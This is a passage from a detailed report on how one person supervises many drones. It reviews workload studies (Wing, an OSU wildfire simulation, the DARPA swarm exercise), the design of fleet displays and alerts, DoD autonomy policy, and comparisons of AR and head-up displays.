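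Half the pilots were slow to spot a change that should have grounded 30 drones. This is probably the most worrying result in the study, and it is unrelated to fleet size.

#### What the experiment left out

The researchers asked no level 1 questions, so they didn't test whether pilots had seen basic facts such as a drone's battery level. They also excluded the rarely used "land now" command. All the scripted events concerned traffic or weather, which affect the fleet as a whole, so no pilot had to find one failing drone among 76, the task where fleet size should matter most.

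Six pilots are also too few to show that failures are rare. The researchers calculated that six pilots gave them an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is reasonable for comparing average workload. But safety depends on unusual failures, and even if all six pilots had handled an event perfectly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

Wing provided the pilots, the simulator, the building and some of the staff who ran the sessions, and it would save money if regulators accepted larger fleets. Oregon State University says that NASA funded the work. The collaboration let the researchers test working fleet supervisors on the system they use every day, which few laboratories can do, and the report contains enough detail for outsiders to find its weaknesses. The researchers had predicted that fleet size would make no difference, but finding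 no difference in a small experiment is weak support for that prediction. In a stronger test, they would state in advance how much extra workload or delay is acceptable and then show that the true effect is smaller.

The researchers described this as Phase I, a baseline using factors they expected to have little effect. Phase II is meant to vary factors that might cause trouble, such as the size of the area, its geography and how densely the drones fill it. No Phase II results appear to be public yet. Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess published a related modelling study in 2025. In it, the number of delivery drones had a small effect on workload, and the cognitive and visual demands of particular tasks seemed to explain most of the changes. Bhagat Smith and Burgess also worked on Phase I, so the 2025 study is not independent confirmation.

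### Four large aircraft over a wildfire

Oregon State University has also tested a much smaller fleet, with less reassuring results. *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes a simulated wildfire near Sisters, Oregon, where certified pilots each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft that dropped water or fire retardant. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, as Wing's do, but their supervisors had much more to do than Wing's.

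An air boss, who coordinates the aircraft at a fire, gave instructions by radio. For a take-off, the supervisor had to select the right aircraft, arm it, send the command, then hold down a radio button and confirm. The airport had no control tower, so the supervisor also listened to other pilots and was responsible for keeping the four aircraft clear of theirs.

The pilots managed four aircraft successfully, even in complex situations. They did worse when they had to avoid other traffic, especially when two aircraft entered the airspace at the same time from distant places. The university's article doesn't give the number of participants or any scores, so readers can't judge how large the drop was. The finding is still a useful warning, because these pilots had trouble with about a twentieth as many aircraft as Wing's pilots had in their second session.

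The distance between the two intruders may be part of the explanation. A supervisor can follow two nearby aircraft in one area of the map but has to keep switching between two that are far apart. In Wing's large-fleet sessions, the two crewed aircraft were far apart, and the pilots made 18% more fixations than with a single crewed aircraft. In the small-fleet sessions, the two aircraft were close together, and fixations fell by 11%. Fleet size also differed between the sessions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

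The bigger difference is that Wing's software avoids traffic itself, while in the wildfire simulation the supervisor had to change the aircraft's path. Two intruders gave the supervisor two separate tasks with deadlines, while radio calls continued and the other aircraft kept flying.

### One commander and a swarm of about 100 robots

Military field exercises provide evidence from real vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the last exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop robot swarms for use in cities. The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. A single commander used ground robots, small drones and simulated vehicles to search the town, gather clues and find a target.

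The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and normally gave orders to groups of vehicles. When the commander ordered a survey of a building, for example, software picked suitable vehicles nearby, and they planned their own routes. Julie Adams, who led the study, compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments, according to Oregon State University. The team also wrote mission plans beforehand, so one signal could launch dozens of vehicles.

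Two commanders took turns across 12 shifts. The sensor algorithm estimated their workload every five seconds, producing 12,181 usable estimates. Of these, 377 (3.1%) indicated overload and none indicated underload. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, usually in short bursts.

The timing of these bursts is more informative than the total. The longest lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, when hardly any vehicles were moving. The communications network kept failing, the team was restarting its systems and the commander was trying to issue orders that didn't go through. About half an hour later, the same commander's workload stayed mostly normal with more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks, although simulated vehicles are easier to command because they don't block one another and always carry out their tasks.

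The number of vehicles did contribute to overload on another day, when visitors watched the first 35 minutes and the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible. Vehicles blocked each other around the launch area, and the commander issued extra orders to free them and send out more. During this period, 16% of the workload estimates indicated overload, compared with 5% for the rest of the shift. The commander also reported very high stress, which can inflate the estimates by raising heart rate and breathing rate.

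One commander felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software's choice of vehicles. The commander once had to pick simulated drones out of a staging area that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. In terms of fan-out, each vehicle took much more of the commander's time, although the number of vehicles was the same. A fleet that one person can manage with group orders may be far too large for that person to manage one vehicle at a time.

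The study has serious limits as evidence about ordinary supervisors. Both commanders had helped develop the system over four years. The researchers couldn't measure the commanders' eye movements behind the headset, so they used a model to estimate visual workload, although the job was primarily visual. The noise meter failed at some point in every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values from a realistic range.

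A ratio of 1:100 also depends on which people are counted. Only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but others changed batteries, watched for hazards, managed the hardware and ran the software that passed on the orders. Another team in the programme divided the work among five roles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a swarm commander who sets objectives and adapts the plan but does not directly command the swarm, along with a swarm operator, a health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff.

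### Communication and the number of aircraft

At the July 2025 meeting of a NASA-sponsored working group on m:N operations, Adams argued that communication requirements, rather than the number of aircraft, drive changes in workload and performance. According to Aptima's summary, she compared three use cases and also named the person's role, the complexity of the environment and the size of the area as factors.

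Talking would add to a supervisor's workload because radio calls are harder to put off than on-screen warnings. A supervisor can usually look at a battery warning a few seconds later, but a radio call comes when the caller chooses, and a busy listener may miss part of it. The supervisor then has to remember the instruction, match it to an aircraft, act and reply. Suppose each firefighting aircraft gets one instruction every three minutes, and each instruction takes 30 seconds to handle. Handling instructions would then take up two of every three minutes with four aircraft, all three with six, and none with 80 delivery drones that nobody calls about.

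But this example also shows that communication and aircraft count aren't really alternatives, because adding aircraft adds communication if each one needs its own radio calls. The count matters less only when the number of calls doesn't grow with it.

The Wing experiment can't settle the question because the simulator left out most of the talking, including pilots' usual conversations with staff at the nests. Going from 10 nests to 24 had almost no effect on workload, but it might well have had one if staff at the 14 additional nests could have called with problems. The other two studies differ from the Wing experiment in too many ways to isolate the effect of communication.

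| | Wing deliveries | Wildfire | DARPA swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 25–30 or 80–100 drones (targets) | 4 large aircraft | About 100 ground and aerial robots |
| Supervisors | 6 company pilots | Certified pilots | 2 of the system's developers |
| Typical orders | Pause all departures | Take off, change a flight path | Search or survey with a group |
| Communication | Answers to the researchers' questions, a chat window to monitor | Radio calls with the air boss, other pilots on the frequency | Conversation with the team, messages by walkie-talkie |
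| Highest demands | Reacting to new weather | Avoiding two distant intruders | Network faults, choosing individual vehicles |

The swarm study offers some support for Adams's view. During the longest overload, the workload estimates for speech were often in the overload range. But the estimates for thinking were in that range throughout, and the commander was talking because the network had failed, so communication may have been as much a result of the trouble as a cause of it.

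A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the same supervisors 20 or 80 drones, with and without regular calls from the ground, in random order. If the calls slowed their responses equally with both fleets and the extra drones made no difference, Adams would be right. If the calls did much more harm with 80 drones, the number of aircraft would matter, but only when the supervisor had something else to do. The second outcome seems quite likely, because finding the aircraft a caller mentions should take longer on a crowded map.

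### From a ratio to a team

The working group, which brings together government, industry and universities, has not settled on a standard number of aircraft per person. It used the July 2025 meeting to choose new topics, including the design of remote crews and ways to validate m:N operations. This is sensible because one ratio is unlikely to suit both a parcel fleet and four firefighting aircraft. But without a standard, regulators would have no benchmark for judging the number a manufacturer puts in its manual, as the proposed Part 108 would require them to do.

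At the same meeting, Mike Politowicz of NASA described plans for flying several aircraft from the agency's Langley Research Center. When an aircraft becomes "unhealthy", its operator may hand it over to someone who can concentrate on it. The A26 models also supported passing a problem to a specialist. A transfer takes time, so the decision to hand over depends on how quickly someone can deal with the problem and whether it needs sustained attention.

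Handovers change the number of drones per supervisor during a shift. Suppose three people supervise 20 drones each. If one of them takes over a failing drone and hands off the other 19, the remaining two have 59 between them, or about 30 each. The company therefore has to show that its supervisors can handle 30 drones, even though its documented ratio is 20. If a second drone fails and another supervisor takes it, the third is left with 58.

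In one shift of the DARPA exercise, two commanders divided the town into east and west. The team had 140 real vehicles in the launch area, its largest number. The researchers monitored one of the commanders, whose workload stayed normal throughout. They think the second commander and the clear division of territory both helped. Network failures also kept many of the vehicles on the ground, which made the shift easier in some ways. Near the end, both commanders were sending vehicles to the same side of town. Neither could see the orders the other was preparing, so they had to coordinate by talking.

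## What a fleet display shows and how it is built

Every fleet display, like those at Fort Campbell, leaves out some data because nobody could read everything that 40 drones send. Its designers have to decide what the supervisor can do without and how to show that information is old or missing.

### From the battery to the screen

The battery charge a supervisor sees is an estimate. A sensor on the drone measures voltage and current. The voltage dips whenever the motors work harder, for example in a gust, so software on the drone averages the readings over a few seconds and estimates the remaining charge. Averaging removes these temporary dips, but it also means a real drop in charge takes longer to show.

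The drone then sends its charge estimate by radio, along with its position, speed and other data. The link has limited capacity, so the drone sends only a sample of its readings, and some of those are lost when buildings block the signal or distance weakens it. The rest travel through a network to the control room, which may be in another state. Software there compares the estimated charge with a limit. It may wait a few seconds before raising an alert, so that a reading close to the limit doesn't make the alert flicker.

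Suppose averaging takes 5 seconds, the next message leaves up to 2 seconds later, the network adds 1 second and the final check takes 5 seconds. The alert can then appear 13 seconds after the actual charge fell below the limit, and the supervisor still has to notice it.

A display needs a different limit on how old each kind of data can be. A battery reading that is 13 seconds old is harmless, because a drone that can fly for 20 minutes uses only about 1% of its charge in that time. But at 60 mph the drone also travels more than 1,100 feet in 13 seconds, so a position that old could put it on the wrong side of a helicopter's path.

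The display also summarises data. It may show a charge of 41% as a green dot, and 40 green dots as "40 normal". A careless design would keep the dot green after a drone stopped sending data. Showing "39 normal, 1 no recent data" would be much safer, because nobody knows whether that drone is still working properly.

Operators do miss lost links in practice. In the MPATH trials at NASA's Langley Research Center, where each operator had only one drone, Politowicz and colleagues recorded a lost link that an operator noticed only after the flight. Another comment describes an operator who noticed a lost link and then learned that it was normal. This is arguably worse, since an operator who is told often enough that lost links are normal will stop reacting to them. Operators also asked to see when the data on each nearby aircraft was last updated and where it came from, such as ADS-B or a local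 radar.

When a drone's position is out of date, the display can fade its icon, print the age of the data beside it and draw a circle around the last known point. If the drone's maximum ground speed is v and the data are t seconds old, a circle of radius vt contains every place it could have reached. At 60 mph the radius grows by 88 feet a second and reaches a third of a mile after 20 seconds, so the circle soon becomes too big to be much use. By then the drone is probably following its programmed lost-link procedure, so the display can add the expected route, as long as it can't be mistaken for a measured one.

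### One screen for 100 drones

NASA's Ames Research Center has built an experimental interface for one person supervising 100 small drones. *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* (Scheff, 2021) describes the interface as a map with a panel on either side.

| Part | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Map with a moving icon and planned route for each drone | Seeing where aircraft are and where they are going |
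| Left panel | List of drones and their missions | Finding out what a particular drone is doing |
| Left panel | Recently viewed drones | Getting back to a drone after an interruption |
| Left panel | Events and alerts | Deciding what needs attention |
| Right panel | List of drones with their telemetry | Checking battery and altitude |
| Right panel | Text chat | Coordinating with other people |
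| Right panel | Checklists under tabs | Following the steps for a rare problem |

The list of recently viewed drones is useful only when a supervisor has more than one aircraft to watch. Without it, a supervisor of 100 drones who leaves a faulty one to answer a message may have to search for that drone again.

Aviation experts whose jobs resembled the future supervisor's tried the interface in simulated food deliveries over downtown San Diego. With 12 drones, they used the map to follow individual aircraft and their missions. With 100, they reported spending less time on drones that were flying normally and relying more on the side panels. This makes sense because icons overlap on a crowded map, while software can sort a table by battery level. But the 12-drone simulation involved an airspace reservation and the 100-drone simulation involved two faulty drones, which would also lead people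 to check the telemetry.

The experts were confident they could manage the problems with either fleet without handing a drone to a colleague. Their confidence is encouraging for the layout, but it is only a self-rating.

### MPATH and the aircraft in focus

MPATH's designers started from QGroundControl, a widely used open-source control program that NASA's operators already knew. They ran 45 online design and programming challenges with 96 participants and merged features from the best designs. A map fills most of MPATH's screen, and a column of panels on the right groups information by task. One panel shows the drone's status, another shows whether the ICAROUS avoidance software is active and whether it has detected a conflict, and a third lists the top three emergency landing sites from Safe2Ditch.

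Grouping related information saves the operator from searching several parts of the screen to answer one question. Operators can also move, collapse or remove the panels. However, a collapsed panel can hide an alert, and the operators asked for alerts that stay visible in any layout. In a shared control room, a personal layout could also slow down a colleague who takes over the desk.

The operators rated MPATH's usability highly overall, but its average ratings fell below the midpoint on two questions that are rather important for a fleet supervisor: whether on-screen messages were clear and whether error messages explained how to fix the problem.

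In 2022, a researcher used MPATH to control two aircraft at once, one real and one simulated. Pop-up alerts got in the way when the researcher switched between aircraft, and the screen gave too little information about whichever aircraft was not selected. Politowicz and colleagues recommend letting the operator switch aircraft with one click, making the selected aircraft look clearly different, and asking the operator to confirm the selection before any command.

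MPATH's operators confirm an action by sliding a bar, but the researchers warn that this can become a reflex, and a confirmation only helps if people read it. They also want emergency commands to be quick, and one request was for a return command that takes less than five seconds. A sensible compromise would be to put the drone's number on the confirm button and highlight the same drone on the map, so that operators can check they have the right drone without an extra step.

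### Alert levels

An alert's level should match what the supervisor has to do about it. The most developed such scheme comes from detect-and-avoid standards for large drones. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) lists the levels in the first phase of these standards, which drew on NASA's research.

| Alert | Expected response | Time before the aircraft get too close | Spoken words |
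|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Manoeuvre immediately | 25 seconds | "Traffic, Maneuver Now", twice |
| Corrective | Manoeuvre after air traffic control approves | 55 seconds | "Traffic, Avoid" |
| Preventive | Monitor the traffic | None given | "Traffic, Monitor" |
| Guidance | None; the traffic would matter only on a different course | None given | None |

"Too close" means, roughly, within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. The full definition also includes a 35-second time criterion. Coloured bands show which headings would lead to a conflict.

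NASA developed its display requirements assuming that each pilot had one aircraft. To test whether the requirements would still work with more, Rorie and colleagues gave pilots one, three or five simulated aircraft modelled on the Reaper, a large military drone. Pilots could focus on only one at a time. If another had a conflict, a banner appeared, and the pilot could click it to switch to that aircraft.

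The banner worked reasonably well, but switching between aircraft took time. When a conflict involved an aircraft out of focus, pilots took about two seconds longer to send a command with three aircraft and about three seconds longer with five. When two aircraft had conflicts at once, the one out of focus waited 28 to 30 seconds on average. Those conflicts began with a corrective alert, nominally 55 seconds ahead, so the pilot was responding at about the point where the alert would turn into a warning. Pilots still rarely let aircraft get too close, but a longer queue would have used up the remaining time. A fleet standard should probably account for how many other alerts are waiting.

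These levels don't transfer directly to parcel delivery. A helicopter 4,000 feet away may be no threat to a small drone that can drop quickly, and telling Wing's supervisors to manoeuvre would be useless because they can't steer. They need to know when the avoidance software has failed to find an escape route, or when departures should pause because of traffic.

A more general method derives the alerts from a safety analysis. Ljungren and McLaughlin (2024), in *Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)*, describe an FAA-funded project that did this for one operator with several drones. The main new danger it identified was that an operator with divided attention would make a mistake or fail to act. The team listed every task that needed the operator and automated what it could. For instance, a drone returns to a safe landing zone by itself when its control link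 has trouble. For the remaining tasks, the team created visual and audible alerts.

### Nuisance alerts and grouping

MPATH's operators usually got several nuisance alerts per flight, which would be unworkable with a fleet. If 40 drones are always in the air and each flight lasts five minutes, the fleet makes 480 flights an hour. Even one nuisance alert per flight would give the supervisor one every 7.5 seconds.

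Politowicz and colleagues suggest letting the operator mute a particular message for the rest of a flight, with a quick way to restore it. In a fleet, muting a faulty sensor's message on one drone is reasonable, but muting the same message on all 40 could hide a real problem on another drone.

Grouping alerts gives the supervisor fewer to read without discarding any. If satellite navigation fails across a district and 20 drones start landing, the supervisor learns much more from one alert that covers all 20 than from 20 separate ones. But a group can hide the one drone that isn't landing as it should, so the display should take any drone that doesn't respond as expected out of the group and give it its own alert.

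How to present alerts from several drones remains unsettled. Rorie and colleagues summarise a 2018 workshop whose participants asked whether the warnings, cautions and advisories used in crewed cockpits would work for several drones, and how to distinguish a fault in one aircraft from a fleet-wide one. Some years later, slides from NASA's human-autonomy teaming laboratory still listed how to display and prioritise multiple alerts as an open issue.

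### Three low batteries among 40 drones

In this invented example, drones follow the battery rules in Ljungren and McLaughlin's project. A low-battery caution makes a drone return automatically, and a critical warning makes it land where it is. The assumed figures are 30% charge for the caution, 15% for the critical warning, and 5% a minute for battery use in flight.

A raw list has 40 rows of telemetry, with three of them in red:

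| Drone | Battery | Distance to nest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07 | 29% | 1 mile | LOW BATTERY |
| 22 | 28% | 3 miles | LOW BATTERY |
| 31 | 26% | 2 miles | LOW BATTERY |

Drone 31 looks the most urgent because it has the lowest charge, but the list doesn't show that drone 22 is flying into a 20 mph headwind. It also doesn't show that drone 31 lost its link 50 seconds ago, so drone 31's row is out of date.

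Drones 07 and 31 can fly home at about 60 mph, or a mile a minute. Drone 07 will land in one minute with 24% battery. If drone 31 is returning as programmed, it will land in 70 seconds with about 16%.

Drone 22 can fly at only 40 mph against the headwind, so it needs four and a half minutes to get home. Its battery will fall to 15% in 2 minutes 36 seconds, after about 1.7 miles. The drone will then land automatically, 1.3 miles short of the nest, whatever is underneath.

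A prioritised display puts the drones in order of what the supervisor has to do:

| Order | Drone | Message | Supervisor's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | Headwind: will land 1.3 miles short in 2 min 36 s | Choose a closer landing site now |
| 2 | 31 | No data for 50 s; estimated to land in 70 s with 16% | Check that it arrives |
| 3 | 07 | Returning; will land in 60 s with 24% | None |
| – | Other 37 | No battery alerts | None |

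Sorting by charge would have put drone 22 second, so colour and sorting alone aren't enough. The display has to combine charge, distance, wind and the drone's own rules into a prediction. This makes the display more helpful, but it can also be wrong in more ways. A bad wind estimate, for example, may put the rows in the wrong order, so the supervisor should be able to open each row and see the numbers behind it.

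The first task also requires that the supervisor be able to choose a landing site. With only "pause" and "land now" commands, the supervisor could at best make drone 22 land earlier, while it is over a safer place. The headwind might still be a good reason to pause departures, since other drones will soon have to fly home through it.

### What to hide in normal flight

A fleet display should always show the number of drones in each state, crewed traffic, the weather, the condition of the links and any open alerts. Supervisors don't need the voltage of every healthy drone or 40 planned routes on the same map, so the display can leave these out until somebody selects a drone.

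If the same automation flies the drones and selects what the supervisor sees, then when it misses a fault, the reading that would reveal the problem also stays hidden. The 2018 workshop asked whether automation should be able to add or remove information at all. A cautious answer is that it may add any information but should remove only what the supervisor can restore with one click.

A display can also show a problem before it is serious enough for an alert. The NASA laboratory proposed a "risk-based" interface that identifies trends early and suggests ways to respond. For example, it could show that a drone's battery is draining twice as fast as those of its neighbours, even though the charge is still above the limit. This would help with faults that develop slowly, but not with a sudden motor failure, which has no trend to display.

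### Modes and predicted paths

A drone's mode is the set of rules it is following, such as flying its route, avoiding traffic, returning or holding position. Two drones side by side on the map may be about to do different things because their modes differ. MPATH's operators wanted it to be easier to see when the mode changed and whether the automation was active. It would also help if a fleet display showed who or what started the change. A drone that a colleague has called back may need no attention, while one that returns by itself may have a fault.

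The display should also distinguish "off" from "unknown". If the avoidance software stops reporting, a label such as "not active" could be false, and the supervisor might act on it.

Intent is where the automation plans to go next. During a reroute, MPATH can draw the new flight path and surround the drone's icon with bands that mark safe and unsafe directions. For a fleet, it seems best to draw paths only for drones that have left their routes.

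A flat map shows height poorly. A helicopter and a drone may overlap on screen while hundreds of feet apart, and an operator who has to look elsewhere for their altitudes can miss a change. MPATH's operators asked for altitudes next to the icons and a side view of the flight path. The operator with two aircraft also found a separate three-dimensional display very useful, though that is one person's opinion.

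### The transparency levels

Transparency is how far a display reveals what the automation is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory organised this into the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, published in 2014. Its levels follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and prediction. Here they are for a drone that has rerouted around a helicopter:

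| SAT level | What the display reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and plan | Drone 17 has left its route to avoid traffic. It is following the new path on the map to the same customer. |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | A helicopter would have crossed its route in 40 seconds. A shorter detour would enter a no-fly zone. |
| 3 | Expected outcome and uncertainty | It should deliver one minute late and land with 35% charge. If the helicopter turns north, it will reroute again. |

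MPATH's redrawn path belongs to level 1, and its heading bands and conflict status give some of the reasons at level 2. MPATH doesn't show the expected delay or the battery charge on landing, which would be level 3.

These features depend on the drone sending the data. In the MPATH trials, the aircraft's configuration prevented this, so operators mostly flew without the features. They complained that the drone's path during avoidance and its chosen site during an emergency landing were unclear, and they asked for heading bands. The complaints show that operators want transparency, but not whether MPATH's features provide it.

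Showing all three levels for 40 drones would give the supervisor too much text to read. A fleet display could show level 1 for drones that have departed from their plans, and everything else only for the drone the supervisor selects. Level 3 should appear automatically when the predicted outcome is bad, as with drone 22's landing. The model is a way to classify the information on a display, but only experiments can show how much of that information supervisors can use.

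### Commands for one drone or all of them

NASA's laboratory has worked on "plays", which are prepared sets of actions that a person can start with one command. A play for one aircraft might reroute it after a landing site closes. A fleet-wide play might land every aircraft in an airspace emergency. The laboratory also planned handover plays, which would use live workload measurements to recommend which colleague should take over an aircraft.

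Rorie and colleagues give the example of a fire on board. The pilot calls the "fire" play, and the automation releases the suppressant and runs the checklists while the pilot contacts air traffic control. They also propose "working agreements", which set in advance when the automation may act. If the pilot is already dealing with one traffic conflict, for example, the automation could be allowed to resolve a second one by itself.

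The worst mistake with fleet commands is applying them to the wrong number of aircraft. A supervisor might land 40 drones when they meant to land one, or pause a single drone when a storm requires pausing the whole fleet. The button should therefore state the number of aircraft, as in "Land 40 drones", and fleet commands should be placed apart from those for a single drone. A pause in departures is easy to reverse, so it can be quick to issue. Landing the whole fleet should require a slightly more deliberate confirmation.

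### Official requirements

Civil requirements for fleet displays are fairly limited. The detect-and-avoid standards are detailed but did not account for one pilot overseeing several aircraft. For small drones, Ljungren and McLaughlin used the timing analysis in ASTM F3442, a performance specification for detect-and-avoid systems, to set how fast a drone must descend. They also required the control room to show safety data for every aircraft and let a second person take over, but they based these requirements on their own safety analysis rather than a display standard. Wing's 2025 waiver listed particular readings and alerts, and Europe's SORA calls for a clear interface, with stricter proof at higher risk levels.

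US military policy addresses the interface directly, though only for weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has three interface clauses. The interface must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by making clear which actions are theirs and which are the system's;
- give transparent feedback on the system's status;
- provide clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off.

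The purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets. A separate clause requires relevant personnel to be able to understand, audit and explain the technology and its data sources.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover delivery drones or unarmed military surveillance drones. Its first clause is still a good test for a civil alert. "Drone 22 low battery" fails because the supervisor can't tell whether to act, while "Drone 07 returning, no action needed" passes. But the clauses contain no measure of awareness or response time, so a developer could claim to meet them without showing that operators step in correctly.

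The previous edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for "traceable" feedback. The 2023 edition changed this to "transparent" feedback and added the example about who took which action. The newer wording is better because an operator needs to understand the status during the engagement, and a record that investigators can follow afterwards might count as traceable.

The directive's current wording may not last long. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and requires annual reviews after that. No new edition appears to be public yet, so the January 2023 clauses are the latest available text.

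## Head-up, mixed-reality, sound and touch displays

Fleet displays are usually flat screens, which show height poorly and make operators look away from the sky. Headsets, sounds and vibrations could help with these problems, and researchers have built many such displays for drone operators. But few experiments compare them with an ordinary screen, and most of those experiments use a single drone.

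### Four kinds of display

A head-up display puts symbols in the user's line of sight, so a pilot can read a battery level without looking down. The symbols stay in the same place in the user's view, whatever is behind them. Military pilots have used such displays since the Second World War, and smart glasses now give pilots of small drones the same basic capability, according to Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Worldwide College of Aeronautics Instructor Highlights Augmented Reality Pros and Cons*.

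Augmented reality (AR) fixes symbols to real objects. For example, a ring around a distant drone stays on it as the drone moves or the user turns their head. Mixed reality (MR) places virtual objects in the room, such as a model city on a real table. Virtual reality (VR) replaces the room with a simulated scene.

Researchers don't use the term "augmented reality" (AR) consistently. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University treats head-up displays as a form of AR. *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* (Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for information added to a robot's video, which doesn't require a headset.

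| Display | Supervisor who can see the drones | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Head-up | Useful: alerts stay in view while the eyes follow the drones | Little benefit, since a monitor is already in front of them |
| Augmented reality | Useful: labels show which drone is which | Works only on live video from a drone |
| Mixed reality | Possible, but the model competes with the real view | Useful: a 3D model shows height |
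| Virtual reality | Unsuitable, because it hides the drones | Possible, but it also hides colleagues |

A display that draws a ring around a drone could help someone who runs a light show or watches several spraying drones. It is no use to a Wing supervisor in Texas whose drone is in Virginia, and Wing's supervisors have no camera picture to draw the ring on. For a remote supervisor, mixed reality seems the best fit because the supervisor can still see colleagues, which matters when they hand over aircraft.

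Much of the research is about making piloting easier, which doesn't help a supervisor who never flies by hand. *IGUANA* (2025), for instance, proposes a mixed-reality system to replace the usual control sticks for consumer drones.

### Registration error, clutter and attention capture

Registration error is the gap between a virtual symbol and the real object it should mark. It can arise because the system is wrong about where the drone is, or because it is wrong about which way the user is facing. The second kind grows with distance. If the headset's estimate of direction is off by an angle θ, the symbol for a drone at distance d appears about

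d × tan θ

to one side. An error of one degree moves the symbol 3.5 metres at a distance of 200 metres, which could put a label on the wrong drone in a tight formation. Delay adds to the error, since a drone at 60 mph travels more than five metres in a fifth of a second.

On a table-top model at a scale of 1:500, a three-metre error shrinks to six millimetres. This may make the model misleading, because a drone inspecting a wall from three metres away could hit it while its miniature still seems to be in the right place.

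Clutter is a bigger problem in a headset than on a screen because symbols can cover the aircraft. *SafeSpect* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes an AR display for building inspections, developed with professional pilots. The pilots rejected a battery ring around the drone, a tilt indicator and animated wind arrows, and one called the tilt indicator "more disturbing than helpful". They were looking at only one drone. A supervisor of 40 drones would see 120 symbols if each drone had a ring, a label and a line to the ground.

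A headset also shows only what is in front of the user. *An Augmented Reality Interaction Interface for Autonomous Drone* (2020) reports a user study in which some participants stood still, as they would at a desk, and then complained that objects were outside their field of view. Several kept losing track of the virtual drone they had selected.

Attention capture happens when a head-up display's symbols hold the user's attention so strongly that they may miss real objects behind the symbols, even while looking in the right direction. In a NASA experiment published in 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price had eight airline pilots make landing approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator, with and without a head-up display. On some approaches, an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway. The pilots took 4.1 seconds on average to respond with the display and 1.8 seconds without it, and two never saw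 the obstacle while using the display. However, they followed the approach path more accurately with the display, so a test of flying accuracy alone would have made it look like a clear improvement.

That experiment used crewed aircraft, but pilots in the *SafeSpect* study described something similar. An early version marked a loss of satellite navigation with a red cross above the drone. Two pilots said the cross drew too much attention away from the drone's actual position, so the designers replaced it with a faint disc underneath the drone. One pilot complained that the floating camera picture "forces you to look at it". Several pilots, however, found the collision warning around a distant drone too easy to miss.

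### Comparisons with a tablet or screen

Xu and colleagues compared two versions of their AR display with a tablet. Fifteen amateur pilots each used one drone to look for defects on simulated buildings. They wore VR headsets, and the street, drone and tablet were all virtual. One AR version showed all its information at once. The adaptive version showed mainly the camera picture and route during automatic flight, then switched to safety information when it detected a problem or the pilot took over. The order of the three displays varied between pilots.

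| | Tablet | AR, everything shown | AR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 17.5 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| Workload (Bedford, 1–10) | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated performance (1–7) | 4.2 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Defects marked | 83% | 79% | 72% |
| Average distance from route | 2.8 m | 2.8 m | 2.6 m |

Pilots rated their awareness and workload significantly better with the adaptive display than with the tablet. They also thought they had performed better with AR, but they didn't find more defects. With the adaptive display, they missed over one more defect per building than with the tablet. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but a study of 15 people is weak evidence that AR doesn't impair defect detection. The claim that the adaptive display helped "without compromising task performance" is therefore too strong.

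Neither performance measure counted collisions, although the researchers had put trees and a maintenance platform in the drone's path. The tablet was virtual and probably harder to read than a real one, so the comparison may also have been unfair to it.

Some participants didn't trust the adaptive display to show what they needed. They rated access to safety information at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the AR display that showed everything and 3.9 for the tablet. One professional pilot found it stressful when information didn't appear at the moment he wanted it. A fleet display that hides healthy drones could cause the same unease.

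In a simulated search-and-rescue task with one small drone, operators scored higher on objective questions testing their awareness when they used a head-up display instead of a conventional one. Their workload, performance and self-rated awareness didn't change significantly, according to the Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab. The scores also depended on the operators' experience and the order in which they used the displays. In *Set Your Sights High*, Rebensky (2020) concluded that self-ratings and the number of targets detected weren't sensitive enough to reveal a difference. That is possible, but the display may also have improved operators' awareness without changing their performance.

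*Leveraging Augmented Reality for Improved Situational Awareness During UAV-Driven Search and Rescue* (2024) compared AR with radio. Ratings of mental demand fell from 63 with radio to 46 with AR, and frustration fell from 60 to 24, yet participants felt they had performed better with radio. The result may be useful for teams that exchange locations by voice, but it doesn't help a company choose between a headset and a monitor, because the study didn't compare AR with a screen.

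Roldán and colleagues compared VR headsets with screens for monitoring more than one drone. Their 24 participants, mostly students, watched replays of missions in which two small drones looked for fires and intruders in a room of about five by seven metres. Each person used a screen for one mission and a headset for another. Some versions of the displays showed predictions of which drone mattered most and which was in danger. The researchers stopped each mission twice and asked ten questions each time about where the drones were, what they were doing and what would happen next.

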